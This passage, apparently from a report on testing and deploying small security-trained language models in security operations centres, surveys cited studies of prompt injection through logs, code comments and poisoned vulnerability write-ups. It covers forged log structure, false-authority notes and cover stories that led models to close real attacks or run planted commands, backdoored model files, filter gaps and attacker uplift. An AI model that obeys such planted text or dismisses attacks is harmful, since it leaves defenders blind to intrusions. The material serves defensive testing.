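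A team should run some cases through the model several times. Bianco ran each of his configurations five times and recorded how far the lowest score fell below the median, reasoning that an unexpectedly poor answer hurts a SOC more than an unexpectedly good one helps it. The team can set a limit for the worst run as well as for the average.

After the silent trial, a few analysts use the model on real work. The team now has to test the analysts and the model together. It can do this as Bono did, by mixing in closed cases with a deliberately wrong answer. If analysts catch fewer of the attacks in these cases than they do unaided, the tool should show only the evidence and no verdicts. The analysts need to know that such cases exist, and the software must keep the test cases separate from real incidents.

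Once the model is in regular use, the team should check a random sample of the answers that analysts or software accepted, because checking only rejected answers would miss the mistakes that got through. A sample of 300 with no serious errors puts the rate of serious errors below about 1 percent. The sample should include high-confidence answers, since people are least likely to question them. When the team learns of an incident from another source, it should also review the model's answers about the earliest alerts.

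The assistant needs retesting after any change to the model file, its compression, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the log format or the confidence threshold. The team compares the old and new versions case by case and repeats a short silent trial on current work. A local model changes only when the organisation changes it, whereas a hosted one may change on the provider's schedule. The data changes in either case, so even an unchanged model needs testing on a new set of recent cases every few months.

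## Testing against text written by attackers

Tests on ordinary cases measure mistakes that no attacker tried to cause. Mezzi and colleagues left attackers out of their study of threat reports, arguing that the models caused enough security problems without them. But a security assistant reads text written by attackers, who benefit from its mistakes.

### Attackers write part of the evidence

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, in order to change what it does. An attacker targeting an ordinary office assistant has to get it to read a particular document or web page. Reaching a SOC's assistant is easier, because logs record what strangers send. A web server logs the address each visitor requests and the browser name the visitor's software supplies, and a login system logs the user names people try. Attackers choose all of this text, as well as the wording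 of phishing emails, the strings inside malware and the comments in code they contribute. Log4Shell also relied on hostile text in a field that the program would log.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) gives an example of how a log field can produce a wrong summary. An attacker tries to break into a website's database by putting database commands in a web address. The attacker also adds text that imitates the end of the log, followed by a fake verdict that the entry is harmless. The server correctly stores the whole address, and the assistant's software later pastes the entry into a prompt and requests a summary. The model receives the evidence and the fake verdict as one piece of text, with nothing reliable to show who wrote which part. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini described the entry as "routine application traffic", although the database attack was plainly visible. An analyst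 who read only the summary would have no reason to open the log.

### Measured attacks on logs, alerts and code

Pandey and Bhujang tested each combination of attack, task and defence on 120 malicious log entries that they generated themselves. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never made GPT-4o-mini label an attack harmless. False claims of authority, such as a note that seems to come from a SOC manager, often worked, and so did forged structure, as in the example. The table shows each attack's success rate in percent. For summaries, success includes cases where the model leaves out the malicious activity or plays it down.

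| Attack and task | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked fields and keyword filter | Marked fields and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, labelling | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Forged structure, labelling | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| False authority, summary | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Forged structure, summary | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| False authority, recommended action | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
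| Forged structure, recommended action | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

No defence stopped both attacks on any task. Limiting the model to a few prewritten answers prevents it from repeating the attacker's words, but those words can still influence which answer it chooses. Summaries are also hard to monitor. In the 96 percent case, none of the summaries labelled the entry harmless, so software that looked only for that label would have missed every successful attack.

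Attackers can sometimes mislead a model more effectively with a convincing excuse than with an instruction. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's logs and had Google's models close alerts they considered harmless. Adding fixed instruction-like text caused Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to close one extra case and Gemini 4 to close no extra cases. Canale then used another model as an attacker that saw each verdict and tried again. It succeeded with cover stories, such as a claim that the operations team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Telling the model to treat every field as data doesn't help against this, because the cover story is false information rather than an instruction.

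Flash-Lite closed 19 of the 46 attacks in this test without any hostile text. The attacker got it to close 22 percent of the other 27 on the first attempt and 56 percent within eight attempts, for a total of about 34 of 46. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 without hostile text and 17 percent of the rest after one attempt, and three more attempts added none. A test that tries each hostile text only once can therefore badly underestimate the risk for some models.

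Planted text can do more damage if the model can run commands. In *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), eight models investigated cloud logs that contained planted repair instructions, while the test software intercepted their commands. When the models had permission to fix problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86 percent of runs, GPT-4o in 53 percent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When told only to report, Llama still issued it in 30 percent of runs, and no other model exceeded 2 percent.

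Llama also issued dangerous commands in 44 percent of runs on harmless logs, some of which described repairs staff had already completed. It evidently followed repair steps in a log as instructions, whoever had written them. Recognising an attack didn't guarantee safe behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 72 percent of runs but issued dangerous commands of its own in 19 percent.

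Attackers can also put misleading text in source code. *ALIBI* (2026) describes a coding agent that adds a vulnerability along with comments meant to hide it. The comments don't change how the program behaves. The paper tests the agent against four vulnerability detectors, ranging from specialised open-weight models to frontier systems with several agents. The most effective comments steered the detector's reasoning or cited made-up results from other tools, and revising comments using the detector's feedback made them succeed more often.

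### Model size and security training

A larger model isn't reliably harder to deceive. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) compared several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with Llama 3.1-8B on 480 prompts. Attacks succeeded 47 percent of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, 42.5 percent on a compressed 14-billion-parameter version and 27 percent on Llama. In *INFUSE* (2026), a broader test of agents, attacks succeeded in 26.3 percent of runs against GPT-5 and 8.4 percent against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model sometimes failed, and resistance depended more on the model family and its training than on general ability.

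Fine-tuning a model on security data can make it easier to deceive. *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) fine-tuned seven models on about 55,000 security examples and scored their resistance to prompt injection from 0 to 1. All seven scores fell sharply. Llama 3.1 8B, from the family Cisco used to build Foundation-Sec, fell from 0.95 to 0.15. Size did not protect the models, as the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi 3 Mini fell from 0.88 to 0.40 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 0.85 to 0.20.

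These figures are a warning about fine-tuning, but they don't predict how a particular product will do. The models went through the training examples, which included phishing and malware, ten times. There was no comparison with fine-tuning on other subjects, so it is unclear whether the loss comes from fine-tuning in general or from the malicious examples. The tests also used general attacks, not text hidden in logs.

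Buyers have reason to test Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct against prompt injection. In Cisco's own report, Weerawardhena and colleagues state that the company did not explicitly train the model to resist such attacks and added no safety filter to its output. They recommend that users add protection themselves. The model's refusal of harmful requests helps little against prompt injection, because a request to call an alert routine is not obviously harmful.

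Publicly available weights also help attackers test their text in advance. Canale's attacker needed to see verdicts, which a real SOC would not normally reveal. But an attacker who knows or guesses which open-weight model the SOC uses can download it and try cover stories on their own copy for as long as they like. They still don't know the SOC's prompt or rules, so a text that works on their copy may fail against the SOC's.

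### False reports, altered records and tampered models

An attacker can also put false information in the sources that an assistant relies on. *ARBITRA* (2026) considers attackers who alter threat reports through compromised intelligence sources, so that software extracts the wrong techniques and passes them to intrusion detectors. These attackers need only a rough idea of what the software does. One sentence can be enough to mislead a model. When Qian added false CVEs to a report, two inexpensive models accepted nearly all of them.

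In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested how false write-ups affect agents that retrieve documents before trying to exploit a vulnerability. A write-up might claim that a protection built into the software blocks the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted the false claim for seven of eight CVEs published after its training data ended. It rejected the claims about all three older, well-documented CVEs, including Log4Shell. Each write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to produce and could mislead every agent that retrieved it.

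Park and colleagues attribute this to what the model can check. It can reject a false claim about source code by reading the code, and one about a well-known flaw from its training. But it may have neither kind of evidence for a claim about how an outside component behaves when it runs. Small models hold fewer facts, so they probably have to accept more claims without evidence. Retrieval is therefore riskiest for newly published CVEs, which are also the ones analysts most need it for.

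Two defences worked when better evidence was available. Instructing the model to separate claims it could verify from those it couldn't cut its acceptance of attackers' claims from 100 percent to about zero on five challenges. Retrieving several sources also helped if one of them was correct. If nobody has written a correct account yet, neither defence can supply one, and the assistant should mark the claim as unconfirmed and pass the decision to a person.

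Misleading text can also get into public vulnerability records without any break-in. The submitter writes the description and often the severity score, and NIST now checks far fewer records. A submitter who wants a flaw to look minor can leave out that attackers need no password, and a model that scores severity from the description will probably score the flaw too low. Comparing the record with the software maker's notice and an independent analysis can expose the omission, unless they all copy the same text.

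False text can also enter a model's training data, where it is harder to remove than from a document collection. Someone who alters the model file could make the model behave normally except when a particular name or address appears, and ordinary test scores wouldn't reveal the change. ElZemity and colleagues discuss the risk of compromised models but test for it only indirectly, so there is little evidence on how often security models are compromised.

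A team can reduce the risk by downloading the model from the developer's own account and comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the published one. If the team needs a compressed version, it can make one from the original instead of using a stranger's copy. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody changed the file after publication, but not whether the developer's training data contained false text.

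### Defences and their gaps

Filters that look for injected text miss a lot of it in logs. Shah ran 32 hostile texts through filters from Google, Microsoft and an open-source project. Google's caught none, and the other two caught one each. All three detected the same texts without the surrounding log format. Amazon's filter didn't inspect this kind of input.

A stricter filter catches more hostile text but also holds back more harmless text. On a collection outside its training data, the 4-billion-parameter SecJev from Chen and colleagues caught 99.8 percent of injected texts and wrongly flagged 32.6 percent of clean ones. At those rates, if 10 of 10,000 texts a day were hostile, it would catch all 10 and also flag about 3,257 clean ones. Removing every flagged text from the assistant's input would hide real evidence, and sending them all to analysts would give the analysts another queue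 to review.

Limiting what the model can do is more dependable, because the limits hold even when an attacker's text deceives the model. Antares is Cisco's set of small models for finding vulnerable files, and its command-line tool combines such limits with a filter. The table lists the protections that Vijay and colleagues describe, and the last column gives the main gap in each.

| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
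|---|---|---|
| Temporary read-only copy of the repository, without links that lead outside it | Changes to the real code and access to other folders | The copy still contains any hostile comments |
| A short list of inspection commands, with credential folders off limits | Running programs and opening stored passwords | The model can read a password left in an ordinary source file |
| No network access for the agent | Sending code to an address planted in a file | The tool itself sends file names and code excerpts to the machine that runs the model |
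| Quarantine of suspected injection text | Recognised attack patterns reaching the model | Believable excuses pass, and a false alarm can hide relevant code |
| A person checks the reported files | Acting on a false finding | Nobody checks a file the model didn't report |

If the model runs on an outside service, the third gap means private code leaves the organisation. The tool can also keep prompts, code excerpts and commands in local records until somebody deletes them, so those records need the same protection as the code.

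With these protections, a deceived Antares can't damage the repository. The main remaining danger is that it misses a vulnerability and reports nothing, which matters most if the team treats an empty report as approval to publish the code. One easy check is to scan the code twice, once with its comments removed. Comments don't affect how the program runs, so a file that the model reports only when they are removed deserves a closer look. This check would still leave misleading file names and other misleading text in the program.

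A fixed rule can determine which alerts the model may close. In Canale's full system, 102 of the 127 attacks that the detectors found went to analysts whatever the model concluded. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, even when an attacker targeted seven of them. It closed the targeted alert in two of those seven cases, but both attacks had another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. With only seven cases, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as 35 percent. In three later simulations, the model lost four attacks even without any hostile text.

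The rule also required 90 percent confidence before the model could close an alert. This requirement had no effect on the small local models that Canale fine-tuned, because they reported 90 percent confidence for every answer. In the same system, one version with 4 billion parameters missed 15 of the 25 attacks, while another with more training missed none but left more false alarms open. A team that replaces a large hosted model with a small local one has to test the whole system again.

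### A test plan for hostile text

The team starts by listing every field the assistant reads and who can write to it. It then takes real intrusions from its private test set and makes three versions of each:

- the original case
- the case with harmless text of similar length added to a field that outsiders control
- the case with hostile text added to the same field

Adding harmless text shows whether extra text alone confuses the model. The hostile versions should cover direct orders, false authority, forged structure and cover stories. The team's own security testers write these and run them on a separate copy of the system. The test set should also include false alarms, including genuine messages about authorised maintenance, because a model that escalates everything would otherwise appear to resist every attack.

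The main result is the change in the number of missed attacks. Suppose the model catches 90 of 100 attacks in their original form and 72 after hostile text is added. If 20 went from caught to missed and 2 went the other way, McNemar's test gives z = (20 − 2) / √22 = 3.8, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The hostile text made the model miss 20 of the 90 attacks it had caught, or 22 percent. Summaries may not include a label, so a reviewer checks whether they mention the attack and describe it as serious.

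Testers should also see the model's verdicts and have a fixed number of retries, such as eight, with the results recorded after each. The team needs to run these tests on the real model rather than a simulated one. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier research, and it predicted that direct orders would succeed 92 percent of the time in a case where GPT-4o-mini never followed them.

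To test retrieval, the team adds one false document about a recent CVE to a copy of its collection. It then asks the model about that CVE twice, once with a correct document also available and once without. In the second case, a good answer describes the false claim as unconfirmed.

Finally, the team lists what the assistant could do if every defence failed.

| Permission | Possible result of deception | Limit |
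|---|---|---|
| Write summaries | An analyst overlooks an attack | Show the original log lines beside the summary |
| Reorder alerts | An attack drops to the bottom of the queue | Keep severe alerts at the top by a fixed rule |
| Close alerts | An attack disappears from view | Send high-risk alerts to analysts regardless of the verdict |
| Block network addresses | The organisation cuts off its own customers | Require an analyst's approval for each block |
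| Run commands | An attacker gains control of a machine | Allow only a short list of read-only commands |

The team can then use the test results to decide what the model may do. If hostile text causes a model to miss 22 percent of attacks, it might still explain commands or draft summaries that an analyst checks against the log. It shouldn't close alerts, because an attacker who found one false explanation that fooled the model could reuse it on every machine they entered.

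## Judging what the model adds for an attacker

Attackers can also use these assistants, and the developer of an open-weight model never sees what they ask it. The harm depends on which skills the model has and on what an attacker could do without it.

### Five skills and their two uses

| Skill | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker | What both can already get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a vulnerability | Working out whether a system is exposed and how to repair it | Understanding what a flaw allows | Public records, software makers' notices, researchers' write-ups |
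| Ranking flaws by severity | Deciding what to patch first | Choosing which flaws are worth the effort | Published scores, CISA's list of exploited flaws |
| Locating flawed code | Repairing a flaw before release | Finding a flaw that nobody has repaired | Code scanners, general models |
| Describing attack techniques | Writing detection rules and searching logs | Planning | ATT&CK, published incident reports |
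| Writing convincing text | Incident reports, warnings to staff | Deceptive messages | Almost any general language model |

A model's explanation of a vulnerability saves reading time for both attackers and defenders. It helps beginners most, because experts can understand the vulnerability record unaided. For a newly published flaw, a small model has only the public text to work from.

Severity ranking helps defenders more than attackers because defenders know which products they run. They can combine a public CVSS score with an inventory of their machines, as in IBM's test of re-scoring flaws for particular products. An attacker can't learn from the score which organisations use a product or have left it open to the internet.

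Security training has improved small models most at root-cause mapping, which is of little use to an attacker because knowing a flaw's CWE doesn't help anyone break in.

Locating flawed code is the skill most equally useful to attackers and defenders. Vijay and colleagues trained Cisco's Antares models to find exploitable vulnerabilities in any repository, and call them a "dual-use artifact" for that reason. Defenders can scan private code, including before release, while attackers see only code that is public or stolen. But defenders also have to write a fix and get it installed everywhere, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Finding flaws faster therefore helps defenders only if they can also fix them faster.

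Tagging a report with ATT&CK techniques mainly helps defenders, because attackers already know what they are doing and ATT&CK describes hundreds of techniques for free. Carrying out a technique also takes much more than describing it. This assessment changes if a model can run commands and react to the results.

Security training adds little to a model's writing, since general models of the same size already write fluently. Attackers who want a more convincing message need facts about the recipient. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers asking models to identify who holds which post in a large company's finance or security department. A small model without internet access has few such facts.

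### Uplift depends on the comparison

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a given model than with what is already available. One way to measure it is

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the alternative

The result can change completely with the alternative. Suppose beginners try a set of practice tasks on an isolated test network, with these invented success rates:

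| Help available | Success rate | Uplift from the security-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10% | +14 points |
| Web search and a general open model with 8 billion parameters | 22% | +2 points |
| Web search and a security-trained model of the same size | 24% | – |
| Web search and a frontier service | 45% | −21 points |

The 14 points measure what a language model adds to a search engine. A developer deciding whether to publish a security-trained version of an already public model should look mainly at the 2 points, because withholding the new version would prevent only that much. The last row applies to attackers who can get a frontier service to help them. Attackers whom the service refuses to help or has banned have to use an open model.

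A success rate also leaves out cost. If two models succeed equally often and one costs a hundredth as much per attempt, an attacker with a fixed budget can make a hundred times as many attempts with it. The extra attempts help most where software can check whether each one worked, because if a person has to check them, that person's time soon becomes the limit.

### Defensive tests don't separate the two uses

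WhiteRabbitNeo is a line of open models that its developers tuned for offensive security and deliberately left uncensored. Such models have legitimate uses, since companies pay testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Weerawardhena and colleagues compared DeepHat, a later model in the line with 7 billion parameters, with Cisco's assistant for defenders and two general chat models. Scores are in percent.

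| Test | DeepHat-v1-7B | Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench root-cause mapping | 66.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 57.2 |
| CTIBench multiple choice | 64.5 | 64.4 | 61.7 | 64.4 |
| CTIBench severity | 80.8 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| CyberMetric, 500 questions | 86.9 | 83.0 | 84.7 | 85.9 |
| SecBench | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.3 | 76.7 |
| SecEval | 88.0 | 83.3 | 85.5 | 87.0 |

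The model for attackers matches or beats the model for defenders on five of the six tests. Cisco's lead on root-cause mapping is 2.8 points, but the two models differed by only 0.1 in IBM's run. A reader couldn't tell from these scores alone which model was built for which purpose.

The earlier WhiteRabbitNeo-V2 is another example. In a comparison by Kassianik and colleagues, its 8-billion-parameter version scored within 0.6 points of plain Llama 3.1-8B on all four security tests, including 63.1 against 63.0 percent on root-cause mapping. Offensive tuning evidently changed what the model was willing or able to do while barely affecting the abilities these tests measure.

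People's lawful and criminal requests are also hard to tell apart. Mayoral-Vilches collected 26 million prompts that people sent through CAI, a tool for running security tasks with language models. An automatic classifier labelled 36.4 percent of them offensive and 4.4 percent defensive. The sessions included bank assessments, competitions and paid penetration tests, which use the same commands as criminal attacks. The system owner's permission makes the work lawful, but the prompt may not mention it.

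### What tests of misuse measure

Knowledge tests are the easiest to run. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, hence "proxy" in the name. A low score is some reassurance, but a high score is harder to interpret because a model can know the answers without being able to do the work. For example, a small general model can outscore human experts on CyberMetric without being a better analyst.

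Capture-the-flag tasks come closer to real attacks. The model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable practice system, so a program can check whether it succeeded. Other tests check whether the model has gained control of a practice machine. Mayoral-Vilches lists results for several small models that researchers trained on such tasks.

PrivEsc-LLM, a model with 4 billion parameters, is built for privilege escalation, which means turning an ordinary user account into full control of a Linux machine. Its developers trained it on 1,000 example sessions and then with reinforcement learning. It succeeded in 95.8 percent of attempts on 12 scenarios held back from training, with at most 20 rounds of commands per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.7 percentage points higher under the same limit. Twelve scenarios are too few to represent the variety of real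 machines, but the result fits the pattern seen with Antares.

In another project, reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on cryptography puzzles from 0.35 to 0.88. The score is the share of puzzles that the model solved at least once in eight attempts. If every puzzle were equally hard and p were the chance of solving it in one attempt, the score would be

1 − (1 − p)⁸

A score of 0.35 then corresponds to a p of about 5 percent, and a score of 0.88 to about 23 percent, so the model still fails most single attempts. These failures matter little to an attacker who can retry freely and check the answer automatically, but they matter a great deal if they set off an alarm.

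Results are much weaker on broader tasks. Pentest-R1, another specialised agent, completed 24.2 percent of AutoPenBench, a set of penetration-testing tasks, and 15.0 percent of the capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench. A 32-billion-parameter agent called xOffense completed 79 percent of sub-tasks in a test that included AutoPenBench. At that rate, it would complete a task with five sub-tasks only 31 percent of the time, if success on each were independent.

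These tests leave out the attacker's skill. A beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer, and an expert may not need the model. A trial that randomly assigns people to different kinds of help measures uplift directly, but detecting a small effect takes a very large trial. With the invented rates above, about 53 people per group would be enough for the 14-point gap between web search and the security-trained model to exceed the 95 percent margin of error. The 2-point gap between the two open models would take about 3,400 per group. Such trials can therefore rule out a large effect of security training, but they can hardly ever show that it has no effect.

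### Small models and the flaws that Claude Mythos found

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a limited-access model that had found serious flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested whether cheaper models could recognise two of those flaws. Fort argues that the system around the model matters more than the model itself. Fort has a commercial interest in this claim as the founder of AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities.

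The first flaw was in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort gave eight models the function that contained it, told them the function handled data from the network, and asked for a security assessment. All eight found the flaw. The smallest was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 20 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token. Only this model is clearly small in the sense used here. The others included Qwen3 32B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, and none was a specialised security model.

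The second flaw, in OpenBSD, required careful reasoning about how numbers overflow, and the results were much more uneven. The larger gpt-oss-120b produced a full explanation in one attempt, but Fort gave the smaller version a C, and Qwen3 32B's output described the code as robust.

After a reader's challenge, Fort also tested the repaired FreeBSD function. Six models each read it three times, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. gpt-oss-20b did so every time, so its warnings could not help distinguish the repaired function from the flawed one. The two versions are very similar, so the models might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary functions. Fort writes that these errors make the system around the models essential.

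The main limit of AISLE's test is that somebody had already done the search. The models received one function, often with a hint about what to consider, and had no tools. Fort states these limits and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, gave five large models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. None of the 80 attempts produced a complete and correct finding. When given only the relevant FreeBSD function, however, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the flaw in all eight attempts. The test included no small models, but an untrained small model is unlikely to do better with a whole file.

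The two tests' results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Recognising a flaw in a few dozen lines of code no longer takes a frontier model, but finding one in a large codebase is still hard. Attackers can narrow the search with other software, as AISLE does. Semgrep found that filtering the code with fixed rules first worked better than giving the model a whole file. Such a system can work, since AISLE has had more than 180 vulnerabilities confirmed in real projects. But AISLE used a range of models and its own experts, so that record doesn't show what an attacker could do with a small model alone.

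### Software that called an open model

Investigators have described two programs that used an open-weight model while running. The table also includes PROMPTSPY, which used a closed one.

| Software | Model | Parameters | Specialised in security? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 32 billion | No, tuned for programming | A real attack on Ukrainian government bodies |
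| PromptLock, August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | No, a general model | University research |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Not published | No, a general model | Malicious software for Android phones |

Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, discovered the LameHug malware in emails that appeared to come from a ministry. According to AI Incident Database's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), a translation of the team's alert, the malware sent written task descriptions to a language model and received commands in return. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a Ukrainian government statement, links the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a group controlled by Russian special services. Google, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, says it was the first it had seen query a language model in a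 live operation.

LameHug sent its requests to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, so a provider could have noticed or blocked them. The attackers would have avoided that risk by running the same model on their own server.

The security company ESET found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, and announced it as AI-powered ransomware. The Hacker News (2025) reported that ESET considered it a proof of concept, not a working criminal tool. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* later reported that researchers at New York University had built it for a study called "Ransomware 3.0". According to Infosecurity Magazine, they had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, and ESET didn't know where it came from.

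PromptLock therefore shows that a 20-billion-parameter general model can support such a program in a laboratory, but it isn't evidence of what criminals use. Like LameHug, it was designed to contact a model on another machine, so the model didn't need to be small enough to run on the victim's computer. Neither program used a model trained for security. Two cases are too few to show what attackers generally prefer, but neither suggests that attackers had been held back by the lack of a specialised model.

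### The case that attackers gain

A company that runs a hosted model can watch for misuse and close accounts. Google says it disabled accounts and other resources that the attackers behind PROMPTSPY were using. Neither measure works on a model that runs on an attacker's own computer. The attacker can also remove the model's refusals and keep using it for years after the developer withdraws it.

A small model's low cost also matters. In Vijay and colleagues' test, Antares-3B searched code about as accurately as GPT-5.5 for less than a hundredth of the cost. An attacker would still have to sort through many false alarms, but one looking for any flaw in any of thousands of projects can keep the few obvious candidates and ignore the difficult ones, whereas a defender responsible for one project has to examine them all.

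AI in general already seems to help less capable attackers. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) describes criminals and state-sponsored groups using it to automate and expand their operations. Anthropic studied people who used AI for cyber operations and rated a third of them as medium or high risk in the first half of the study period and 56 percent in the second. It also found that the most skilled were no longer the only ones using AI across all stages of an attack. If small specialised models match frontier models on more of these stages, as PrivEsc-LLM did on one, attackers will be able to get similar help without a provider monitoring its use.

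### The case that they gain little

Attackers clearly prefer the strongest models they can get. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes professional services that supply attackers with anonymous premium accounts for commercial models. It also found that Xanthorox, which its sellers marketed to criminals as an independent model, relied on commercial services whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed. Infosecurity Magazine mentions a criminal who used Claude to develop and distribute several versions of ransomware.

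Attackers can also add security knowledge to a frontier model without training anything. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw some of them experiment with an add-on for Anthropic's Claude Code that contains more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports. In the same report, the group describes criminals who planned large-scale attacks using a flaw unknown to the software's maker. It has high confidence that an unnamed AI model, probably not Google's own, helped them find and exploit the flaw. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that by November attackers were using groups of AI agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions. An assistant that answers questions about CWE numbers adds little to what attackers can already do with these tools.

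Kassianik and colleagues at Cisco argue that serious attackers have the computers and data to train private models, while defenders face restrictions on commercial ones. They offer no evidence that attackers are doing this, and Cisco has an interest in the conclusion. But PrivEsc-LLM's 1,000 example sessions suggest that many groups could train a small model for one offensive job. Withholding a single defensive model wouldn't prevent that.

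Defenders are short of staff, which is another argument for releasing small models, particularly where privacy rules exclude hosted ones. Attackers don't seem to lack known flaws, since by VulnCheck's count they exploit only about 1.4 percent of those published. But they may leave the rest alone partly because turning a flaw into a working attack takes skilled work. If so, attackers are short of staff too, and a model that does this work would ease both shortages.

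### Weighing the two cases

The evidence about which models attackers prefer is biased towards hosted ones. Google and Anthropic learn much of what they know from their own services, and neither can see a model running on a private server. Investigators sometimes recover an attacker's tools, which would reveal some local models but not one used only to study flaws or write messages before the attack. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that attackers rarely use local models.

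Mayoral-Vilches offers some indirect evidence that privacy alone may not draw many attackers to weaker models. Users of his tool routinely pasted working passwords and the names of live systems into prompts, although they knew that others were logging the prompts. He concludes that they accepted the risk to stay competitive. Attackers might also accept logging to get a stronger model, though criminals have more to fear from a log than paid testers do. His company also supplies the dataset to customers who want to train private models.

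On present evidence, a specialised model that answers questions, such as Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, probably gives attackers very little that a general open model of the same size doesn't. Its largest improvement is in a task attackers don't need. Models trained to act, by searching code or running commands, deserve more concern, because security training has made some of them as good as frontier models at particular tasks. A model's parameter count and the word "defensive" in its description are both poor guides to this difference.

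### Evidence that would settle more of it

| Evidence | Result that would suggest attackers gain | Result that would suggest they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of beginners with a security-trained model or a general one of the same size | A large gap between the groups | A gap too small to measure |
| Small agents on complete, unfamiliar practice networks with active defenders | Success close to that of frontier agents | Success only on narrow tasks |
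| Small agents searching whole repositories, including repaired code | Many real flaws and few false alarms | Results that take longer to check than a manual search |
| Tools that investigators recover from intrusions | Local security models in a growing share of cases | Mostly hosted or general models |
| Attackers' behaviour after a hosted service closes their accounts | They move to local models and keep up their pace | They switch to another hosted service or slow down |

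Alongside the repository test, evaluators need to measure how long defenders take to go from finding a flaw to installing its repair. If small models halved the search time for everyone but repairs still took months, attackers would have longer to use the flaws they found. Defenders could benefit more than attackers if the same models also helped maintainers write and check repairs.

Public totals can't show how much a small model helps attackers. Google's count of newly disclosed and exploited flaws is higher this year than last, but frontier models improved over the same months, and far more people were searching for flaws. A rise in attacks after a small model's release could be due to either of these changes rather than to the small model.

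Uplift also changes after release. A security-trained model that beats every open alternative today may be no better than a general one a year later. New tools may also let it do things its developer never tested. A developer who measures uplift just before publication therefore has to measure it again when either the alternatives or the tools around the model improve.

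## Setting refusals, access and release terms

A developer who has measured uplift still has to decide what the model should refuse, who may have access to it and on what terms. Refusals are the easiest of these to test. Cisco has published refusal scores for its security models, and those scores depend heavily on how the model is set up.

### Cisco's refusal scores

HarmBench is a public collection of requests that a model should refuse. Yang and colleagues sent 400 of them to Cisco's models and to Meta's Llama, and counted a refusal or a safe answer as a pass. They ran Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning with and without a system prompt, a standing instruction that the software places before every request. They also tried adding Llama-Guard-3-8B, a separate Meta model that reads requests and answers and blocks those that break a safety policy.

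| Configuration | Pass rate | Requests failed | Lowest possible pass rate on the 67 cybercrime requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.75% | 149 | 0% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, no system prompt | 54.25% | 183 | 0% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, with system prompt | 93.00% | 28 | 58% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, with system prompt and filter | 98.25% | 7 | 90% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, with its default system prompt | 95.00% | 20 | 70% |

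Yang and colleagues don't break the results down by subject, so the last column shows the worst case, in which as many of the failures as possible were on cybercrime requests.

The filter stopped 21 of the 28 requests that got past the model and its prompt. The filter has as many parameters as the assistant, so without compression it needs another 16 gigabytes of memory.

The system prompt comes with the model, so most users get it by default. The model's download page, *Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning*, published by Cisco's Foundation AI group, which makes these models, gives scores of 93.00 and 98.25 percent but omits the 54.25. A SOC that writes its own prompt might therefore expect a pass rate of 93 percent and get one much closer to 54. Cisco advises keeping the safety instructions in any new prompt, and the SOC should also repeat the test.

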